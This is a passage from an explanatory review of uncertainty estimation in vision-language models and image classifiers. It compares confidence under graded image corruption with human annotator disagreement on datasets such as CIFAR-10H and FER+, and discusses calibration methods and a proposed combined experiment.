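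Kim and Moon also tested whether answer probability carries information that a model's predictions lack. Damage that hurts every model equally reveals little about any one of them, so they first removed the loss expected from the other models' results. They then correlated the remaining actual loss with the remaining signal. They tested 16 models and only one kind of damage, lower resolution. The correlation was 0.23 for answer probability (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.36) and 0.13 for the predicted loss (−0.07 to 0.32).

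Answer probability therefore contains some information about a model's particular weaknesses, but the intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether it contains more than the predictions do. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. A practical test involved picking the image that needed the fewest resources while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. Adding answer probability to the other models' average losses changed the choice by just 0.01 levels.

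The contrast was clearer across kinds of task on undamaged images. For 26 open models, the average correlation was 0.26 using answer probabilities from five questions of each kind, and 0.13 using the confidence the models stated right after answering. Both results describe groups of questions, so they don't show that answer probability can identify a single wrong answer, although it did in Ferdous's test. Many developers also can't use answer probability, because only two of the six proprietary models returned token probabilities.

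### When added noise raises "epistemic" uncertainty

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) appears to show uncertainty rising as it should when images get worse. The task is visual grounding, in which a VLM finds the object that an instruction refers to, such as the right bottle for a robot to pick up. Zhang, Hu and colleagues distrust a model's own confidence because it comes from the same parameters as its mistakes, so they estimate uncertainty using a separate program with a collection of labeled examples.

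For each new case, the program looks for similar examples by comparing the instructions, the match between words and image, and the images themselves. In each comparison, an example's weight shrinks with its distance *d* from the new case, as e<sup>−10*d*</sup>, and the program multiplies the three weights. It reports high aleatoric uncertainty if the VLM was often wrong on the nearby examples, and high epistemic uncertainty if there are few nearby examples.

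Zhang and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the images, blacked out parts of them, put typing errors into the instructions, or rephrased the instructions with unusual words. Estimated epistemic uncertainty rose in all four cases. But to isolate the effect on the estimate, the team gave the altered inputs only to the separate program and kept the VLM's predictions for the originals. Because the VLM never saw the altered inputs, the result can't show that it became less certain, or that it should have.

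What it does show follows largely from the formula. Suppose 50 stored examples lie at distance 0.1 from a clean picture in the image comparison and match it exactly in the other two. Each has a weight of 0.37, so together they count as about 18 examples. If noise increases that distance to 0.3, they count as only 2.5. In a simplified version of the program, the standard deviation around an estimated accuracy of 80 per cent would then grow from about 0.09 to 0.19, even if the VLM found the object just as easily in the noisy picture.

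Calling the estimate "epistemic" is defensible, because adding noisy examples to the collection would reduce it. But the estimate reflects gaps in the collection, not in what the VLM has learned. It also doesn't distinguish unfamiliar inputs from inputs that have lost information. Covering the target object in black removes evidence that training couldn't restore, while rephrasing an instruction keeps its meaning, yet both raised the estimate. An estimate like this could still be useful as a warning that an input is unusual.

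### What a pass and a failure license

As the dumpling example showed, confidence based on sharpness alone can match accuracy at every severity level. It can also produce a respectable AUROC. Suppose a VLM is right on 90, 60 and 30 out of 100 images at three severity levels, and a program that measures only sharpness assigns its answers a confidence of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 at those levels. The AUROC across all 300 answers is 0.78, but within each level it is 0.5, because the program gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

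So a fall in average confidence shows only that something in the system responds to image quality. If wrong answers also get lower confidence than right ones within each level of damage, the evaluator can claim that confidence can help decide when to defer, for this kind of question and this kind of damage. Extending that claim to other kinds of damage is risky. Qwen2-VL-2B's answer probability distinguished wrong answers from right ones well under motion blur and after images were shrunk and enlarged, so an evaluator who had tested only those might have approved it. But in severe low light, deferral based on that probability would have let confident guesses through. Borszukovszki and colleagues tested noise, blur and compression, but not darkness.

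One well-supported failure is enough to refute a claim that a model's confidence can be trusted on bad images in general. The evaluator first has to confirm that accuracy fell and that the label from the clean image was still fair for the corrupted one. If stated confidence fails, that is a reason to stop using it, but the model's answer probability or its refusals may work better. When those fail too, as answer probability did for both small models on dark images, raising the confidence threshold won't help much. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, so that the system can ask for another photograph.

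## Does any of this bear on images that people find ambiguous?

A quality check would reject the dark photograph but accept the one of half-moon dumplings, which is undamaged. To test whether a model's confidence is appropriate for such images, an evaluator needs a measure of ambiguity that doesn't depend on damage, usually how much people disagree when they label the undamaged image.

### Measuring disagreement

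The evaluator asks many people to label the same image and records the human label distribution, the share of annotators who gave each label. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, summarize it as normalized entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log p_i$$

*K* is the number of available labels and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of annotators who chose label *i*. The entropy is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes spread evenly over all the labels. With ten labels, an even split between "cat" and "dog" gives log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. If 50 people say "cat" and one says "dog", the entropy is 0.04.

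Singh and Pakrashi used two datasets. CIFAR-10H adds about 51 human labels to each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. FER+ contains small greyscale pictures of faces, and up to ten people chose one of eight emotions for each picture. The FER+ test set has 3,572 images.

The two datasets show different kinds of disagreement. Much of the disagreement on CIFAR-10H probably arises because the pictures are too small to show much detail. The disagreement on FER+ is closer to that over the wedding guest in the coverage table, whose face people read differently. CIFAR-10H is also unusually easy. In the ten datasets that Schmarje and colleagues assembled, the average share of annotators who agreed with the majority ranged from 65 per cent, on pictures of pigs, to 95 per cent, on CIFAR-10H.

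### Eight models against the annotators

Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained image classifiers from three families on each dataset. They then checked whether the models were unsure about the images that divided the annotators, counting an image as divisive if even one annotator chose a different label.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators divided, models unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
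| Both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |
| Both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Annotators unanimous, models divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Rank correlation between one model's uncertainty and human entropy | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.41 to 0.55 |

They treat the first row as the critical failure, because no confidence-based rule can flag an image on which every model is sure. But the 50.4 per cent depends heavily on the size of the two groups. Suppose every picture were clear and each rater, human or machine, made random errors 2 per cent of the time. A group of 51 would be divided on 64 per cent of the images and a group of eight on 15 per cent. The actual figures on CIFAR-10H are 64 per cent for the annotators and 16.5 per cent for the models, so group size alone could produce a gap this large.

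But random slips don't explain all the disagreement between annotators. About 4.6 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10H differ from the majority's choice. If those dissenting votes were spread at random, about 91 per cent of the images would have at least one. Fewer do, so the votes must be concentrated on certain images. Annotators also tend to confuse particular classes, such as deer with horses and cats with dogs.

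A fairer comparison would be to draw eight annotators at random for each image and count how often all eight agree. If one of an image's 51 annotators disagreed with the rest, that annotator would be in only 16 per cent of such draws. Singh and Pakrashi don't report this comparison.

The FER+ figure is stronger evidence because the groups are of similar size. All the annotators agreed on 28.0 per cent of the faces, and all eight models agreed on 56.3 per cent. When annotators disagreed, they were also more divided than in CIFAR-10H. The average entropy on the faces that divided people is 0.34, about the same as an even split between two emotions. The equivalent average for CIFAR-10H is 0.12, the same as if four of 51 annotators dissented and all four chose the same label.

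Models can agree on a label without being confident, since all eight could pick "sad" with a probability of 0.4. Singh and Pakrashi therefore also looked at the 49.1 per cent of FER+ images on which the models' average confidence was above 0.95. Human entropy on those faces averaged 0.156, compared with 0.247 for the whole test set. A face would have an entropy of 0.156 if one person in ten chose a different label from the other nine. A strict confidence threshold removes some of the faces that people disagree about but leaves many others.

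Singh and Pakrashi answer the question in their title with "largely not", which slightly understates how well the models do. When the models disagreed about a face, the annotators were also divided 88 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for all faces. On CIFAR-10H the figures are 85 and 64 per cent. Disagreement among models is therefore a useful sign that people may find an image ambiguous, although agreement is poor evidence that the image is clear.

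How high the correlations could be is also unclear. If some dissenting votes are mistakes, even a second group of people couldn't predict the first group's entropy perfectly. An evaluator could estimate the limit by splitting the 51 annotators into two halves and correlating the halves' entropies. A correlation of 0.35 would be poor if the limit were 0.9 but respectable if it were 0.5. An earlier comparison, *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025), used one network per dataset and, as Singh and Pakrashi summarize it, also found a weak correlation.

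By the usual standard, most of the models' unanimous answers were right. A majority of the models were wrong on only eight of the 5,044 CIFAR-10H images in the first row of the table, and on 103 of 1,195 FER+ images. Whether the models were overconfident depends on whether the right answer is the majority's label or the label a particular person would give.

### Calibrating to the majority's label

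Suppose 60 of 100 people call a dumpling "ravioli", 40 call it "pierogi", and the dataset records only "ravioli". A model that predicts "ravioli" with a confidence of 1.0 matches the recorded label perfectly, but a randomly chosen person has only a 60 per cent chance of giving the same label.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measure this second kind of agreement in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. For each image, they draw one label at random from the annotators' votes. They then compute ECE against the drawn labels and average it over 100 draws. They call this true-label ECE, though "annotator ECE" describes it better, since an annotator's label can be wrong.

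They show that temperature scaling can make annotator ECE worse. The method chooses the temperature that minimizes a loss on held-out images. If *p* is the model's probability for "ravioli", the loss on the dumpling is

$$-\log p\quad\text{(majority label)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad-0.6\log p-0.4\log(1-p)\quad\text{(all votes)}$$

The first loss falls until *p* reaches 1, while the second is lowest at 0.6. So when a dataset keeps only the majority label, the images people disagree on lower the temperature and raise the model's confidence.

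In a small artificial example, Tao and colleagues generated three clusters of points, with labels in the middle cluster split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced ordinary ECE from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent but raised annotator ECE from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at ordinary ECE would have thought that calibration had improved.

They then tested two networks on CIFAR-10H, using half the images for calibration and half for evaluation. The table gives annotator ECE in per cent.

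| Calibration method | Labels used | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97 | 4.99 |
| One temperature | Majority | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| A temperature for each image | Majority | 4.40 | 4.54 |
| One temperature | All votes | 1.51 | 0.85 |
| One temperature | One random vote per image | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| One temperature | Majority, softened | 1.57 | 2.37 |

A more flexible method didn't help when it still used majority labels. One randomly chosen vote per image worked as well as all 51, so a developer doesn't need a large group of annotators for calibration. The method in the last row needs no individual votes. It takes some probability away from the majority label, based on the model's average uncertainty, and spreads it evenly over all the classes.

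These gains are easy to overrate because most of the improvement can come from lowering confidence by a few points on every image, without identifying which images are contested. On average, 95.4 per cent of annotators agree with the majority, so a model that always gave the majority's label with a confidence of 1.0 would have an annotator ECE of about 4.6 per cent. The first three rows are all close to that figure.

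The Brier score supports this reading, because Tao and colleagues computed it by comparing the model's probabilities with the human label distribution for each image. For ResNet-50, using all the votes instead of the majority label cut annotator ECE by about two thirds but lowered the Brier score only from 0.112 to 0.110. A logarithmic score, which penalizes extreme confidence more heavily, improved by about a fifth.

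The remaining error also occurs mainly on contested inputs. After ordinary temperature scaling, the gap between the model's confidence and the annotators' support for its answer grew with annotator entropy in all three dataset-model pairs the team checked. Tao and colleagues also report large improvements on two sets of skin images, but they simulated the annotator disagreement there using assumptions about which diagnoses dermatologists confuse. Their fourth dataset is text, so CIFAR-10H is their only test on images that real people labeled.

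Corruption tests also miss this ambiguity, because they score each image against the single label of its clean version. Recalibrating on pixelated copies, as Salvador and colleagues did, would probably raise the temperature and might also reduce annotator ECE. That reduction would be incidental, because lowering confidence on every image generally improves results on CIFAR-10H.

### Small noise as a probe

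An evaluator can also add noise to test whether a model's answer to a clean image is stable. Here the noise is meant to reveal existing uncertainty, so it should be weak enough to leave the image's content intact. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to VLMs.

Their method first asks the model for its most likely answer, which is the one to be judged. It then proceeds as follows:

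1. Make ten copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation 20.
2. Ask the same question about each copy, letting the model sample its answer at random.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, using a language model that measures how far apart two answers are in meaning.
4. Pick the most central answer in each group as its representative.
5. Calculate how far apart the representatives are, giving larger groups more weight.

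If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as usual, this noise is almost exactly as strong as ImageNet-C's level 1. The uncertainty score is

$$u=\sum_{k\neq k'}w_k\,w_{k'}\,d(p_k,p_{k'})$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, *p<sub>k</sub>* its representative, and *d* the distance in meaning. Suppose six of the ten answers about the dumplings are "ravioli", four are "pierogi", and the distance between them is 0.5. The sum counts the pair in both orders, so the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. Ten identical answers would score 0.

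Huy and colleagues add noise because a VLM can favor its first reading so strongly that ten sampled answers to the unaltered image are all the same. They deliberately keep the noise at one low level, whereas an earlier method mixed several strengths. They argue that under stronger noise, changes in the answer may reflect changes to the input instead of ambiguity in the original. A graded corruption test, by contrast, relies on changes to the input.

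They tested five VLMs with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On AOKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that also require general knowledge, the method's error-detection AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.80, and it beat every alternative they tried on all five models. Adding the noise raised the AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL from 0.711 to 0.783 with the rest of the method unchanged. The advantage was less consistent on VILP, a set of images that contradict what the question leads a model to expect. The method scored 0.650 on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.535 for sampling without noise, but on Gemma3 the difference was only 0.665 to 0.660.

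All these scores measure how well the method ranks wrong answers above right ones. None measures agreement with human doubt, despite the paper's subtitle, *Do Vision Language Models Recognize Visual Ambiguity?* Huy and colleagues call the VILP images highly ambiguous, but each has one correct answer and is hard because of the model's priors. People who look carefully might all agree on the answers.

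In one of the paper's examples, the model labels an object "pouch", the dataset's label is "bag", and noise makes the model's answers vary between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". The high uncertainty counts as a success because "pouch" is marked wrong. If the dataset's label had been "pouch", the same score would have counted against the method. An evaluator interested in ambiguity would instead ask 50 people to name the object and compare the spread of their answers with the model's.

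It is also uncertain whether the method detects ambiguity in the object. In a supplementary test, Huy and colleagues added noise either to the objects mentioned in the question and answer, which gave an AUROC of 0.791, or only to the rest of the picture, which gave 0.752. They take the difference as evidence that the score reflects visual ambiguity. But 0.752 is well above the 0.711 without noise (assuming the test used Qwen2.5-VL, whose full-image score it matches), so more than half of the gain appeared without any noise on the relevant objects. General instability in the model could explain that part, and instability can predict errors well without predicting whether people would disagree.

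### Damage and disagreement in the same models

A few studies have measured a model's response to both image damage and human disagreement. In Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, a network places each image in an abstract space and estimates how precise that placement is. When the researchers cropped CIFAR-10 test images to between 25 and 100 per cent of their original size, the network's uncertainty rose as the crops got smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The correlation between the network's uncertainty and annotator entropy on CIFAR-10H was only 0.29.

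The gap between the two results probably exaggerates how much better the network tracks crop size than human doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues chose the version of the network that best tracked crop size on validation images, which favours the crop-size result. The crop sizes were also spread evenly over a wide range, while many CIFAR-10H images have an entropy at or near zero, which makes them hard to rank. Still, a developer who had seen only the 0.68 would have expected the network to track human doubt much better than it did.

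Singh and Pakrashi suggest that models miss disagreement among annotators because training on single labels gives them no sign of which images are ambiguous. This is plausible, but better labels may not be enough, at least for a network of the kind Kirchhof and colleagues tested, which had already learned from single labels. When they trained it on the annotators' full votes, the correlation with human entropy was 0.29, compared with 0.28 when they used the original CIFAR-10 labels.

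Larger test suites have included both kinds of test. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested reliability on 40 datasets, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet ReaL-H, a set of human label distributions. They built ReaL-H from individual ratings that an earlier project had collected for ImageNet images. They treat corruption and label uncertainty as separate tasks.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They applied 18 methods of estimating uncertainty to the same type of ImageNet network and ran three relevant tests:

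- Detecting damage: is uncertainty higher on ImageNet-C images at severity level 2 than on clean ones?
- Detecting errors under damage: do wrong answers still get higher uncertainty than right ones as severity increases?
- Matching people: does uncertainty on clean images correlate with the entropy of human labels?

The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, was the best at detecting damage. Its scores did not correlate with human disagreement, whereas the correlation for almost all the other methods was between 0.37 and 0.46. Weiss and colleagues had found a similar contrast with MDSA, a related method. But the Mahalanobis method had an unfair advantage in detecting damage, because its developers' procedure involves fitting it to examples of that damage. Here the examples were ImageNet-C images at level 2, the same level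 as the test images. At level 3, its lead disappeared.

The second test is closer to what corruption testers usually want to measure. For every method except Mahalanobis, error detection stayed almost constant up to level 5, even as accuracy fell below 25 per cent. These methods handled graded damage well by this measure, but they correlated only moderately with human disagreement. The result doesn't hold for all networks, since error detection on CIFAR-10 got worse as accuracy fell.

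Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty estimates separate the two sources of uncertainty. A standard formula for ensembles and similar methods splits total uncertainty into the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions, which is meant to be aleatoric, and the disagreement between members, which is meant to be epistemic. On ImageNet, the two parts had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that allow the split, and mild corruption barely reduced it. A system that relied on this formula would have trouble determining whether to request another photograph or offer two names for the dish. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest combining two separate scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance and the network's ordinary uncertainty, which had a correlation of only 0.15.

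### The missing experiment

These studies don't show whether a model that does better on a graded corruption test also does better on ambiguous images. Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods on one type of network, and most matched people's judgments about equally well. Nobody appears to have tested a range of VLMs on both kinds of image, using either the confidence they state or the probability of their answers. The studies also lack human labels for the corrupted copies, so they can't compare an image that corruption made ambiguous with a sharp image that people find equally ambiguous.

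An evaluator could start with 300 sharp photographs that people agree on and 300 that they disagree on. CIFAR-10H and FER+ images are too small for this, but ReaL-H could supply candidates. The evaluator would corrupt the first 300 at five severity levels and collect 50 answers for each version of every photograph, including the originals, again showing each participant only one version of a photograph. That makes 105,000 answers, slightly fewer than Shen and colleagues collected. Participants should be able to answer "more than one fits" as well as "can't tell", so that the evaluator can distinguish overlapping categories from missing detail.

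The evaluator would then select damaged and sharp pictures with similar splits in the human votes, and ask each model the same questions. The table shows the average confidence three invented models might have in their answers.

| Pictures | Share of people choosing the top answer | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, people agree | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Damaged, people split | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
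| Sharp, people split | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

P responds to both kinds of doubt. Q would do well on a corruption test but fail on the dumplings. R would fail the corruption test but handles ambiguity well. If most models were like P, or were overconfident in both of the lower rows, a corruption test would be a fair guide to how models handle ambiguity. Finding several models like Q or R would show that it isn't a fair guide.

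A model could have the right average while being uncertain about the wrong pictures, so the evaluator should also compare each model's probabilities with the human votes on each picture, as the Brier score does. On damaged pictures, a model may use evidence that people miss, so the evaluator can also check its confidence against the clean-image label.

To test whether one result predicts the other, the evaluator would need many models. With 20 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. As with effective robustness, the evaluator should first remove the part of each score that the model's accuracy on clear pictures would predict.

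A smaller version for classifiers needs no new annotation. CIFAR-10H provides human labels for the same 10,000 test images that researchers already corrupt in graded steps, so anyone with a collection of trained CIFAR-10 networks could test them on both sets. The corrupted copies would still lack human labels, and much of the disagreement between people would still come from the images being so small. But human doubt and image damage have the most in common on these images, so if performance on the two tests were unrelated here, a corruption test would be unlikely to predict much about sharp photographs.
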